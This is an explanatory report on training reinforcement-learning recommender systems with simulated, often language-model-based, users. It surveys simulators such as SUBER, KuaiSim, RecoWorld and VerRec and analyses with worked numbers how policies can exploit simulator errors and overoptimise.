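# Training recommender systems on feedback from simulated users, and the risk of exploiting the simulator

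## Recommenders, reinforcement learning and simulated users

A recommender system selects a few items to show each person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Such systems fill playlists, order the products in online shops and choose the next video in a social media feed. Older techniques include collaborative filtering, which suggests what people with a similar history liked, and content-based filtering, which suggests items similar to those a person already chose. Both learn from records of past behaviour, usually to predict how likely a person is to click on, watch or buy an item.

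In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score over a series of actions. A recommender that learns this way needs many rounds of user reactions, far more than a platform can reasonably collect from its customers. Researchers have therefore long built artificial users, and since about 2023 many have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for this. The recommender then learns to make recommendations that the artificial user responds to well. Whether real people benefit depends on how closely the artificial user resembles them and on whether the recommender learns to exploit the differences.

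### The next click and the long run

Most working recommenders estimate immediate engagement and ignore the long-term effects of recommendations on user behaviour, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), a paper by Google and YouTube researchers. In *RECSIM*, Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) describe a toy world that illustrates this omission. Its items range from "chocolate", which draws a lot of immediate engagement, to "kale", which draws less but tends to raise the user's satisfaction. Satisfaction changes slowly with what the user consumes, so a system that ranks items by the next click will miss this effect and always recommend chocolate.

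Click prediction can also go wrong because people's unprompted browsing differs from their response to recommendations. *RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018) models the link between the two as Φ = f(Λ + ε), where Λ measures how likely a user is to view an item on their own, Φ is the click rate when the system recommends it, f is an increasing function and ε is a random deviation that averages zero. If ε were always zero, browsing history alone would be enough to rank recommendations correctly. The more ε varies, the less useful that history is for predicting which recommendations users will click.

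Planning ahead does not always help much, though. In *RL4RS*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2021) fitted a sequence model to several datasets and compared two ways of choosing five items in a row: taking the most likely item at each step, and searching for the best whole sequence. On data from a shop inside a NetEase game, choosing step by step scored 0.62 of the average for the best sequences. On MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings, it scored 0.99, so planning ahead could add almost nothing.

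### A video feed as a decision problem

A short-video app might show a user three clips on a screen, and three more when she scrolls. Reinforcement learning models this interaction as a Markov decision process.

The *state* is the system's summary of the situation: her profile, the clips she has seen, what she did with each, and the time of day. The *action* is the ordered list of three clips that the system shows next. With 1,000 clips to choose from, there are about 997 million possible lists. The *reward* is a number that scores her reaction. *SARDINE*, a 2024 simulator by Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, uses the number of clicks on the list, and this example does the same. The *transition* is the rule, usually probabilistic, that leads from one state to the next. It covers how she changes (she grows bored with pranks, or develops a taste for pottery) and whether she closes the app.

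The *return* is the weighted sum of a session's rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The *recommender policy* is the rule that chooses which items to show in a given state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose that a user clicks three times on every screen of pranks but tires of them and leaves after four screens. On a mixed feed she clicks twice per screen and stays for ten. Which feed she is shown depends on the discount factor γ, which someone has to choose. At γ = 0 only the first screen counts, so pranks score higher, three clicks to two, as they would with the click predictor. At γ = 0.5 pranks still lead, with 5.6 discounted clicks to 4.0. At γ = 0.95, the value that Wang and colleagues used, the mixed feed leads by 16.1 to 11.1.

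The user's mood, patience and real interests are part of the situation, but the system does not observe them directly. Ie and colleagues give the example of a listener who turns off a song, perhaps because she disliked it or perhaps because the doorbell rang.

### Simulating the reward, the transition or both

A simulator can replace a real user in supplying the reward (whether the user clicks), the transition (whether the user changes or leaves), or both. Wang and colleagues kept the transition simple. The next state is the old one with the chosen item added, preferences stay fixed, and a user who leaves is treated as ignoring every further page. Their learned model mainly predicts purchases, which give the reward. *KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates both the reward and the transition, with separate modules for the user's immediate response, for leaving, and for the number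 of days until the user returns.

The two kinds of error do different harm. If the simulated woman clicks three celebrity clips where the real woman would click one, that is a reward error. The policy will fill the real woman's feed with celebrities and disappoint her from the first screen, but anyone with records of real people looking at such screens could catch the mistake.

Now suppose the simulator predicts every click correctly but overestimates her patience, so that the simulated woman sits through ten screens of pranks while the real one leaves after four. At γ = 0.95, the simulated return for pranks rises from 11.1 to 24.1, above the 16.1 of the mixed feed, and the policy switches to pranks. Checking clicks screen by screen would not reveal the error. Transition errors like this can be found only by following whole sessions, and they matter more when the policy gives more weight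 to future rewards.

When a language model simulates the user, the reward and the transition can also affect each other. Designers often give each simulated user one set of traits for what they like and another for how long they browse. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* that changing how active a user is supposed to be also changes what the user appears to prefer. A researcher who adjusts the transition may therefore change the reward unintentionally.

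### Why platforms do not simply learn from people

Platforms do run experiments on live users, but training a reinforcement learning recommender from scratch this way is risky, because it has to explore by showing people recommendations that may turn out badly. Zhao and colleagues point out that an untrained policy harms users' experience and also yields poor data, which degrades later training. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) gives the expense of collecting online feedback as its reason for building a simulated environment, in which users can drop out mid-session. Many researchers also have no live platform to experiment on.

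Live feedback can also be slow. People can buy a product days after seeing an advertisement for it. Ie and colleagues cite evidence that the quality and number of advertisements change how people respond to them over months, and that more varied video recommendations on YouTube had similarly slow, lasting effects. By contrast, the Go program AlphaGo, which Rohde and colleagues present as a model, learned from many millions of simulated games.

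The remaining option is logged data, the records of what real users did under the recommendations they saw. Platforms have a great deal of it, but it contains no reactions to lists that no one was shown. The NetEase shop had just 283 items, but its display rules allowed about 94⁹ different nine-item pages, or some 570 quadrillion. The logs held 1.7 million sessions. Even if every session had shown a different page, they would cover fewer than one page in 300 billion. Logged data is also skewed by what the old system recommended and where it placed each item. Some items are almost never shown to certain users, and people click more on whatever is at the top.

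Inverse propensity scoring is a partial remedy. It weights each recorded event by the probability that the new policy would show that item, divided by the probability that the old policy did. If the old policy showed the woman a pottery clip once in a thousand times and the new one would show it half the time, each recorded reaction to the clip counts 500 times. As Rohde and colleagues explain, these weights become very large when the new policy is far from the old one, and capping them biases the estimate.

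Wang and colleagues ran into this problem. On their scale, 1.0 means that a new policy earns as much as the one that produced the logs. Plain reweighting gave one policy an absurd score of 130.61. When they capped the weights, almost every sample hit the cap, and four of the five policies scored 1.00. Learning a policy directly from the logs brings a related problem, extrapolation error, in which the method assigns unrealistic values to choices that aren't in the data.

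Logs are good for judging small changes to an existing feed. But the main reason to use reinforcement learning is to find a policy that behaves quite differently, and judging such a policy requires real or simulated users to react to its new lists.

### Three generations of simulators

The first simulators used hand-written equations for how people browse, choose and tire. RecGym simulates shoppers who alternate between browsing a store and seeing advertisements elsewhere. RecSim lets a researcher build a user from a set of interests, a rule for choosing from a list, and a rule for how interests, satisfaction or remaining time change after each item. Researchers can inspect every part of such a simulator, and can train a policy under one rule of choice and test it under another. These simulators were not meant to be realistic, and Ie and colleagues state that they do not expect anyone to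 deploy policies learned in RecSim on live systems.

The second generation of simulators learns user behaviour from logs. Virtual-Taobao imitates the customers of a Chinese shopping site. Zhao and colleagues trained KuaiSim's response module on records from the video app Kuaishou, where the logged interactions cover 0.70 per cent of all possible user-video pairs. But researchers still write much of the simulated user by hand. In KuaiSim, users leave when their patience falls to a threshold. Patience falls faster when the recommendations are poor, and the researcher sets the starting amount, the rate and the threshold.

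Learned simulators can also look more accurate than they are. The best models that Wang and colleagues fitted to the NetEase shop distinguished bought from unbought items well, with an AUC of about 0.91 (the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bought item above an unbought one, where guessing gives 0.5). But their predictions of a session's reward were off by about 36 on average, when the average reward was 91.7. Overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, so the average prediction over all sessions was close to the true average. This doesn't help a policy in training, because it is scored on particular pages, where the errors are large.

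The third generation consists of LLM user simulators, which are large language models that produce the clicks, ratings, comments or exits of an imagined user. Some are role-playing simulators, general-purpose models with a profile and a viewing history in the prompt. Others are fine-tuned simulators, which have been trained further on records of real behaviour. The survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30 papers on recommendation with language-model agents in 2024 and about 90 in 2025. The share that used agents as simulators rose from 13 to 25 per cent.

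Language models have knowledge that no platform's log contains. They have absorbed a good deal about films, books and the people who like them, which is one of the reasons Corecco, Piatti and colleagues give for building *SUBER*, an early training environment of this kind. A language model can therefore produce a plausible reaction to a clip uploaded this morning, for which a log-trained model has no record. It can also give reasons for that reaction. Simulators such as RecSim and Virtual-Taobao model clicks, skips and purchases but offer little insight into the decisions behind them, as *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) observes. The simulator in *More Than a Score* (2026) compares a user's history with a candidate item and writes personal feedback, which then guides the recommender in revising its list. A comment such as "Another prank, and I have seen five" gives the recommender more to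 learn from than a score of zero. However, even a fluently written reason may not match what would have moved a real viewer.

These simulators have fairly well-known weaknesses. Many cannot use images (*Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, 2026), which is a serious handicap in a video feed. Many still follow scripted interaction flows, which limits how varied and coherent their behaviour can be over time (*Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, 2026). The most worrying fault for training is a consistent bias. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated behaviour with three months of records from 200 Kuaishou users. The simulated users acted too often, resembled one another too much and were unrealistically positive and polite. A simulated user who rarely gets annoyed and rarely leaves makes both the rewards and the state transitions inaccurate.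 The models tested, including Claude-4.5-Opus and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest, so the size of the bias may have changed.

### Goodhart's law, the reality gap and simulator exploitation

The rest of this report distinguishes *simulated reward* from *real-user value*. Simulated reward is the score that training raises, computed from the simulator's reactions. Real-user value, which training is meant to improve, is how well the policy serves real people. Clicks, watch time and sales all measure it imperfectly.

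*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. Clicks may be a fair sign of what a user enjoys until the recommender learns to show misleading thumbnails. This can happen with live users as well as simulated ones.

The *reality gap*, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between how simulated and real users respond to the same recommendations. For example, a simulated user might click on three cookery clips that the real woman it represents would scroll past.

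*Simulator exploitation* occurs when a policy raises its simulated reward through the simulator's errors, without a matching gain for real users. For example, if a simulated user clicks on any clip with "heart-warming" in its caption, the policy will learn to recommend clips with that word in the caption, whatever they contain.

A gap between simulated reward and real-user value need not lead to exploitation. If a simulator doubled every click count but had the transitions right, the best policy under it would still be the best for the real user. Errors that favour some lists over others are the dangerous ones, because training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring lists, which may be good or just overrated. Lin and colleagues call the result "training on simulator artifacts". It may not appear at once, because early in training a policy can learn things that are true of both simulated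 and real users, such as that few people want the same clip twice, and simulated reward and real-user value then rise together. *Overoptimisation* is continuing to train after increases in simulated reward have stopped bringing increases in real-user value, and this point can't be detected from the simulated reward alone.

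## Experiments run inside the simulator

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, but a language model simulating a user produces text. Some designers ask the simulated user for a rating and use it as the reward. Others use the model's comments to guide the search for better recommendations but take the reward from logged data. This choice determines which of the simulator's errors a policy can learn to exploit. Whether anyone would notice the exploitation depends on how the designers evaluate the finished policy.

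### Ratings as rewards

SUBER, the training environment that Corecco and colleagues built, has the most direct design. It prompts a language model to rate a film or book as a particular person would, and uses the rating as the reward.

Each simulated user starts as a short biography. The program draws an age from American census figures and picks a hobby and a job from long lists, and a language model called Vicuna writes a description from these details. One user, Emily, is a 37-year-old detective who collects compact discs, likes romance and horror films, and finds action and comedy too chaotic. To get a wider range of tastes for training, Corecco and colleagues drew the users' liked and disliked genres from 2018 figures on American audiences instead of letting the model choose them.

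The policy receives Emily's description and viewing history and picks one film from the catalogue, say *Broken English* (1996). A retrieval step then searches her history for the most similar films, because a full history would soon be too long for the prompt. The prompt combines her description, those earlier films with her ratings, and the new film's plot summary, genres, two lead actors and average public rating (6.6 out of 10). In this example, the model rated the film 8. SUBER adds the rating to Emily's history and returns it to the policy as the reward.

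When Corecco and colleagues let the model keep writing after the rating, its explanation cited Emily's high rating for *Twelve Monkeys*, a science fiction film that it classed as drama and romance. During training, SUBER stops the model as soon as it produces the rating, so nobody would see this mistake, and the policy would still receive the rating of 8.

Two optional steps alter the rating. *Reward perturbation* adds random noise before the rating enters the history, to imitate drifting tastes. *Reward shaping* lowers the reward for repeats. It multiplies the rating by q^(n/Δt), where n is the number of times the user has seen the film, Δt is the time since the last viewing, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, an 8 for a film that Emily has seen twice falls to 2 if she last saw it one time step ago, and to about 5.7 if she last saw it four steps ago. The shaped reward goes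 to the policy but not into her history.

Corecco and colleagues ran four automatic tests of realism on Mistral 7B, a small open model, scoring each from 0 to 1. Simulated users with positive descriptions reliably gave high ratings, and those with negative descriptions gave low ones (1.00). Simulated users mostly rated films in line with their favourite and least favourite genres (0.79). They were less reliable at applying their opinion of a film series to another film in it (0.67). The overall spread of ratings was fairly close to that of real MovieLens users (0.78), although a simulator could pass this test and still give its high ratings to the wrong films. The average over the four tests fell from 0.81 to 0.50 when the rating scale was 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9, because the model can write "10" in two different ways.

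In a small human study, the researchers' colleagues also scored the models' answers for ten pairs of user and film on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 4.47, Mistral 7B 3.80 and Vicuna 3.22. As a control, the researchers picked ratings at random and had Vicuna write a justification for each. These answers averaged 2.87, so Vicuna's own ratings scored only 0.35 points higher than random ones with a fluent explanation. The judges were also assessing how plausible an answer sounded for an invented person, not whether a real viewer would have given that rating.

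The team then trained four standard learning algorithms for 1.6 million steps each. A2C, PPO and TRPO directly adjust how likely the policy is to choose each film, while DQN estimates the future reward from each film and picks the one with the highest estimate. A2C reached an average reward of 7.93, TRPO 7.25, PPO 6.91 and DQN 6.79. About 49 per cent of A2C's recommendations were in genres the user liked and 11 per cent in genres the user disliked, compared with 42 and 15 per cent for DQN.

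DQN's personalisation score was 0.00, which suggests that it recommended nearly the same ten films to everyone. PPO's was 0.99, but their average rewards differ by only 0.12, so PPO gained very little from tailoring its lists to individuals. Some films may please almost everybody, or PPO may have tailored its lists badly. The simulator may also overrate certain films for all users, perhaps because the prompt includes their public ratings. The simulated reward alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

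### Opinions computed in advance

Calling a language model at every training step is slow, and its output sometimes includes made-up facts. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces both problems by using the language model only before training begins. ChatGLM-6B takes each item's name, category and attributes and lists three pros and three cons, with keywords and evidence for each. It also extracts keywords from real customers' reviews. After the researchers filter out the most common and the rarest keywords, each item has one set of reasons to like it, P, and another to dislike it, N.

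During training, three small models vote on whether the user would like a candidate item c. The first is a keyword model, which compares the candidate with items in the same category from the user's history. It computes

α₊ = Σ |P_c ∩ P_i| over the items i that the user liked

α₋ = Σ |N_c ∩ N_i| over the items i that the user disliked

and votes yes if α₊ is larger, no if α₋ is larger, and at random if they are equal. A similarity model makes the same kind of comparison with numerical representations of the keywords' meaning, so that "noisy" can count as close to "loud". The statistical model, SASRec, is an ordinary sequence model trained on logged data. The reward is 1 if at least two of the three vote yes, and 0 otherwise.

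An example from Yelp, the restaurant review site, shows how the vote works. A user had liked two restaurants and disliked a branch of Popeyes, which the system had tagged as loud and crowded. The policy recommended an IHOP, also tagged as loud. SASRec voted yes, but the keyword and similarity models voted no, so the reward was 0. The policy then recommended a bakery that shared no keywords with the user's history. SASRec voted yes and the similarity model voted no, so the reward of 1 depended on the keyword model, which drew a yes at random. Anyone can trace a reward in this system to its cause in this way, which is harder in SUBER.

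Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the same four algorithms that Corecco and colleagues trained in SUBER, using simulators built from five datasets. DQN earned the highest average reward on three datasets and A2C on the other two. On Yelp, DQN averaged 27.56 and PPO 9.97. The researchers attribute DQN's success to its strength in choosing among separate items. But DQN came last in SUBER, where policies make the same kind of choice.

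The paper also compares its simulator with two others, KuaiSim and SUBER. The average reward was 27.56 under the new simulator, 25.35 under KuaiSim and 23.74 under SUBER. These figures do not show which simulator is best, since one that approved every item would score higher than all three. The AUC, which measures how often a simulator ranks a liked item above a disliked one, is more informative. It was 0.674 for the new simulator, 0.658 for KuaiSim and 0.643 for SUBER. Even the best of them ranks the pair correctly only about two times in three, so a policy trained on it receives many wrong rewards.

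### Users who change, complain or leave

Corecco and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users' tastes don't change. In *Lusifer* (Ebrat, Paradalis and Rueda, 2024), a language model revises the user's profile as new ratings come in. It goes through the last 40 films a MovieLens user rated, ten at a time. After each batch, it rewrites a summary of the person's tastes and notes what changed and why. It then rates new films as that person, using the summary and the ten latest ratings.

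Ebrat and colleagues compared these ratings with the real ones they had held out. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.57 stars on a five-star scale. The error was 1.19 with the open model Gemma 3 12B and 1.05 with SVD++, a conventional collaborative-filtering method. For users with fewer than ten past ratings, Gemma's error was 1.18, slightly lower than for three of the four conventional methods but still higher than for SVD++.

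The Lusifer paper does not train a recommender on its simulator and leaves full integration with reinforcement learning to future work. During such training, the simulator would update each user's profile from its own simulated ratings. An early mistake, such as wrongly recording that a user no longer likes comedies, would then influence every later rating, and the simulated user could become less like the real one over a long session.

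*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Meta, lets the simulated user give the recommender instructions. The user goes through a recommended list one item at a time. For each item, a language model reasons about how the user would respond, chooses an action and updates a description of the user's state of mind. The possible actions are to click, comment, share, like, watch for a given number of seconds, skip, or leave. A user who is about to leave can first give an instruction such as "show me more interesting content", and the recommender can then respond with a new list.

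The reward is based on the whole session and can include time spent, number of clicks and how well the recommender followed instructions. A separate language model judges the recorded sessions, and only those that meet its criteria are used for training. The policy could exploit this model's errors as well as the simulator's. Errors in simulating when people leave would also affect the reward directly, since longer sessions earn more.

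RecoWorld is a design, and Liu and colleagues state that they present no experimental results. In their illustration, GPT-4.1 plays a 30-year-old man who likes deep-sea fishing and watches a lobster-fishing video for 20 seconds. When a second hairstyling video appears, he notes that he expected fewer hairstyling videos. To validate the simulator, they propose giving human annotators the same starting lists and comparing statistics for whole human and simulated sessions, which could reveal errors in the simulator's predictions of when people leave.

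### Comments as guidance, logged data as reward

*More Than a Score* describes VerRec, a system from researchers at Tencent and two universities. VerRec uses a simulated user's comments to give a policy the reason a recommendation failed, which a low reward cannot provide.

The policy first reads a customer's history from Amazon reviews and proposes several items, eight in the best setting tested. For each item, a simulator based on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B writes a rating and a short review in the customer's voice, using the customer's past ratings and summaries of other people's reviews of the item. The policy then reads its proposal and the review, and proposes a replacement. In one example, the customer's history included *The Hobbit* and two Harry Potter books, and the policy proposed *Twilight*. The simulated customer gave it 2 out of 5 and asked for "less romance and more adventure",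 and the policy switched to *The Lightning Thief*.

The simulator influences which items the policy tries, but its rating does not count towards the reward. A proposal receives a reward of 1 if it matches the item that the real customer went on to choose in the logged data. The wrong proposals share a penalty that adds up to 1, with the largest shares going to those to which the policy had assigned the highest probability.

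The policy learns from these rewards by *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several proposals made for the same user. The *advantage* of proposal i in a group of G is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where r is the reward and std the standard deviation. Training makes proposals with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO usually limits each update by capping the benefit of changing a proposal's probability too far, and by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference version of itself. VerRec puts the original and revised proposals into one group. It does not apply the cap to the revised ones, but it trains the policy to produce them without having seen the review, so the finished system no longer needs the simulator.

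The researchers tested VerRec on later purchases held out of training. For phones and accessories, the customer's real next item appeared among the top ten recommendations 5.25 per cent of the time, compared with 4.77 per cent for MiniOneRec, which started from the same model but learned from rewards alone. When the researchers replaced each customer's feedback with comments written for somebody else, the results were worse than with no comments. A bad simulator can therefore do harm even when it gives no rewards, but the harm shows up in tests on held-out data.

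*SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division of labour to train a shopping assistant that can search a catalogue, inspect products, ask questions and make recommendations. The simulated customer knows what the shopper needs but not which product is correct, and says what each recommended item lacks. The main reward comes from checking the final recommendation against a fixed set of correct products. The assistant is also rewarded for good search results and for using its tools.

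On ESCI, a set of labelled shopping queries, training raised the share of correct final recommendations from 21.2 to 24.1 per cent. The assistant's NDCG, which measures how near the top of the search results the correct products appear, rose from 32.23 to 35.42 per cent. NDCG was higher, at 36.93 per cent, when GLM-5.1 simulated the customer instead of the default Qwen3.6-Plus.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also had the assistant play its own customer, and trained both roles to make recommendations succeed. On a second set of more complex requests, this version's NDCG was 19.77 per cent, lower than the 22.94 per cent the untrained assistant had reached with a separate model as the customer. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the researchers could not isolate the cause, but scoring against a fixed set of correct products at least revealed the drop. They leave tests with real shoppers to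 future work.

VerRec takes its rewards from logged data, so the policy can't increase its reward by exploiting the simulator. However, it also gets no reward for recommending a book that the customer would have loved but never came across, even though simulated users were supposed to make such discoveries possible.

### One training step

Suppose a designer uses simulated ratings as the reward in GRPO. The policy proposes four lists, A to D, for one user, and an accurate simulator rates them 8, 6, 6 and 4. These ratings differ from their mean of 6 by 2, 0, 0 and −2. The squares of these differences average 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy becomes more likely to show list A and less likely to show list D.

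The table compares this simulator with two others. One rates every list two points too high, and the other does so only for lists with flattering descriptions. Of the four lists, only list B has such a description.

| List | Accurate rating | Advantage | Generous to all | Advantage | Generous to flattery | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.41 | 10 | +1.41 | 8 | +0.90 |
| B (flattering) | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | +0.90 |
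| C | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | −0.30 |
| D | 4 | −1.41 | 6 | −1.41 | 4 | −1.51 |

If the simulator rates every list two points too high, the policy learns the same thing as before, because the mean also rises by two points and cancels the error. If it overrates only flattering descriptions, the policy learns something different. Lists B and C are equally good for the user, but the policy now moves towards B and away from C. It moves towards B as strongly as towards A, which really is better. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if the simulator makes the same error for thousands of users, these small steps add up and the policy learns to prefer flattering descriptions.

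SUBER's prompt could introduce such an error because the simulated user judges a film largely by a plot summary and an average rating, without watching it. If a well-written summary raises the simulated user's rating, the policy will learn to pick films with well-written summaries. A recommender that writes its own descriptions could learn to write flattering ones.

Rating every list too high by the same amount can still cause harm. On a scale that stops at 10, a simulator that adds four points to every rating would give the lists 10, 10, 10 and 8, and the policy could no longer learn that A is the best. This matters because simulated users tend to be too positive. Inflated ratings also distort comparisons between sessions of different lengths. Four screens worth 5 points each total 20, while six screens worth 3 points each total 18. With two extra points per screen, the shorter session totals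 28 and the longer one 30, so the policy would favor the wrong session.

GRPO can also magnify small errors in the simulator's ratings, because it divides by their standard deviation. If the simulator rates the four lists 8.1, 8.0, 8.0 and 7.9, the advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. When the lists are about equally good, a small error can therefore affect the policy as much as a real difference in quality would.

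### Mixing simulated and real data

Simulated reactions can also supplement logged data. *Reinforcement Learning-based Recommender Systems with Large Language Models* (Wang and Arapakis, 2024) adapts a language model to part of a platform's interaction data. The model then supplies a richer description of the user's state and rewards for extra actions. Training uses these actions alongside the logged ones.

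*Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* tests simulated data from its system, A/B Agent, on real records, though with ordinary click prediction rather than reinforcement learning. Researchers from City University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Jilin University built a mock film site with posters and detail pages, and had simulated users browse it until their fatigue budget ran out. They added either 2,518 simulated clicks or 1,884 simulated viewings to about 700,000 real records and trained eight recommendation models on the combined data.

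Adding viewings from simulated users who could see the posters to the training data improved all eight models' predictions of held-out real behaviour. Their AUC rose by between 0.0020 and 0.0052, and the researchers regard a gain of 0.001 as significant in this field. Adding clicks from simulated users who could not see the posters made two of the eight models worse. The gains are surprisingly large for an addition of well under one per cent of the data, and they are reported without error bars, so chance may account for some of them. However, the models were scored on real people's behaviour, so they could not have achieved these gains by exploiting the simulator.

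*Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes training a policy in two stages. The policy first learns from preferences that a language model generates, then continues training in a conventional simulator fitted to a dataset of coat ratings. The paper warns that the policy may get worse at the start of the second stage, because the language model's preferences differ from real users' behaviour. The conventional simulator provides an independent check on what the policy learned in the first stage, but not on what it learns in the second, because the same simulator then provides the rewards and evaluates the policy.

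### When the simulator grades its own student

The systems differ in what trains them and in what grades them.

| System | Source of the training signal | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| SUBER | Simulated ratings | The same simulator, and genres from the users' profiles |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Votes of three models | The same simulator |
| Lusifer | No recommender trained | Held-out real ratings, for the simulator only |
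| RecoWorld | Simulated sessions (planned) | No results |
| VerRec | Logged choices, with simulated comments as guidance | Held-out logged choices |
| SimRec | Known correct products, with simulated comments as guidance | Known correct products, in simulated conversations |
| A/B Agent | Real records plus simulated clicks or viewings | Held-out real behaviour |

When the same simulator trains and grades a policy, a high score may mean that the policy has learned what people like or that it has learned what the simulator overrates. Further testing in that simulator can't distinguish the two, even with new simulated users, because they run on the same language model and prompt. If the simulator gives two extra points to any film with a glowing summary, a policy that has learned to exploit this will score well with new users too.

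SUBER's main result, A2C's average of 7.93, therefore shows only that the algorithm can learn from the simulator's ratings, which was not certain beforehand. It is not evidence that real viewers would enjoy the films. The genre figures are a partial check, since they would expose a policy that recommended films in genres the user dislikes. But the genres come from the same profiles that the simulator reads, and the figures would not expose a policy that picked films the simulator overrates within genres the user likes.

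Evaluating a policy is more informative when the test uses something the policy did not train against, such as logged data, real people or a held-out simulator. None of these is perfect. Logged data favours recommendations that resemble what the old system showed, and a held-out simulator may share the training simulator's mistakes if both are language models.

### Comparing algorithms instead of policies

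A good reply to the charge of circularity is that a simulator may be able to show which learning algorithm works best even if its users do not behave like real ones. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021), a position paper written mostly at the advertising company Criteo, makes this case.

Experiments in a simulator are meant to avoid the weaknesses of other ways to evaluate a recommender. Standard offline measures test whether a system can guess which items people chose, and these scores often correlate poorly with results on live users. They also become less reliable once systems are optimized for them, as Goodhart's law predicts. Reweighting the logs fails when the catalogue is large.

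Aouali and colleagues therefore suggest running each learning method many times in a simulator and checking whether it finds the patterns the simulator contains. Statisticians likewise test their methods on invented data, where they know the right answer in advance. If a method does well, the developers discard the policy it learned in the simulator, along with any exploits, and train the method afresh on real logs.

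A/B Agent offers some support for the view that a simulator can rank recommenders correctly even when its click rates are inaccurate. Users simulated by GPT-4o clicked on 45 per cent of the films from one recommender, DeepFM, compared with 29 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 54 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At most one of these rates can be right, but all three models produced the same ranking of five recommenders, and it matched how well each recommender retrieved held-out real choices. Some of the differences were easy to detect, because the five included a random recommender and one that showed only popular films. More importantly, none of the recommenders had trained on the simulated users' reactions, so none had had a chance to exploit them.

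Rankings look less stable when the algorithms train in the simulator. DQN ranked last of four algorithms in SUBER, but it ranked first in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' experiment on Amazon films, with an average reward of 38.60 against 31.72 for A2C. The two experiments also differ in their data, reward scales and other settings, so the simulators may not fully explain the change in ranking. But a developer who had used only one simulator to choose an algorithm would not have known that the other would lead to a different choice.

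A better algorithm is also better at finding the simulator's errors. If A2C beats DQN in a simulator, it may have learned more about what users want, or it may have found more recommendations that the simulator rewards too highly. The comparison is fair only if the simulator's errors do not favour one algorithm over the other, and simulated reward can't show whether they do.

The argument also covers only the algorithm, not the policy it learned in the simulator. For developers who want to deploy that policy directly, Aouali and colleagues ask, "How do you know the simulator is good enough?" They suggest statistical tests of whether simulated data resembles real data. Retraining on real logs avoids the question but brings back the original problem that logs contain no reactions to lists nobody was shown.

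## What theory says about optimising against an imperfect model of users

No simulator matches real users exactly, so developers need to know which errors a policy can tolerate. The average error is a poor guide, because a few large errors can do more harm than many small ones.

### Picking the best of 1,000 feeds

A platform has 1,000 candidate feeds and picks the one its simulator scores highest. Each score S is the real-user value V plus an error E. Across feeds, V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

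The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. The value to users (V) and the simulator's error (E) contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each makes up about 2.3 of the winning score. Users therefore get, on average, half the value that the simulator predicts for the winning feed. The error averages zero over all 1,000 feeds but is positive on average for the winner, because a feed is more likely to win if the simulator overrates it.

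Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If V and E are independent, normal and average zero, a feed with score s has an expected value of

s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

This simulator exaggerates, but its advice is still good, since a feed picked at random would be worth 0.

Now take a simulator that is exactly right about every feed except for 1 in 500, picked at random, which it overrates by 10. By the usual measures it is the better of the two. Its average error is only 0.02, and its scores have a correlation of 0.91 with real-user value, compared with 0.71 for the simulator with normal errors. But the chance that 1,000 candidates include at least one overrated feed is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent, and an overrated feed will almost always win. When one does, it is worth only about 0.5 on average. (It would be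 worth 0 if there were never more than one, but sometimes there are several and the best of them wins.)

The table shows the average real-user value of the winner for different numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Normal errors on every feed | 1 feed in 500 overrated by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

With 10 or 100 candidates, the simulator with rare errors gives better results. With 1,000 it gives much worse ones, so a developer who compared the two simulators on a small search would choose the wrong one for a large search. With 10,000 candidates, about 20 feeds are overrated, and choosing the best of those brings the value back up. This recovery happens only because no error exceeds 10. If a few feeds were overrated by 100, the search would choose one of them instead.

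Training a policy is a similar search, but over millions of steps it can try far more than 1,000 feeds.

### How errors add up over a session

The selection example treats each feed as a single choice. In a session, an error on one screen also affects what the simulator predicts for later screens. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result, bounds how much these errors can make a policy's simulated return differ from its real return.

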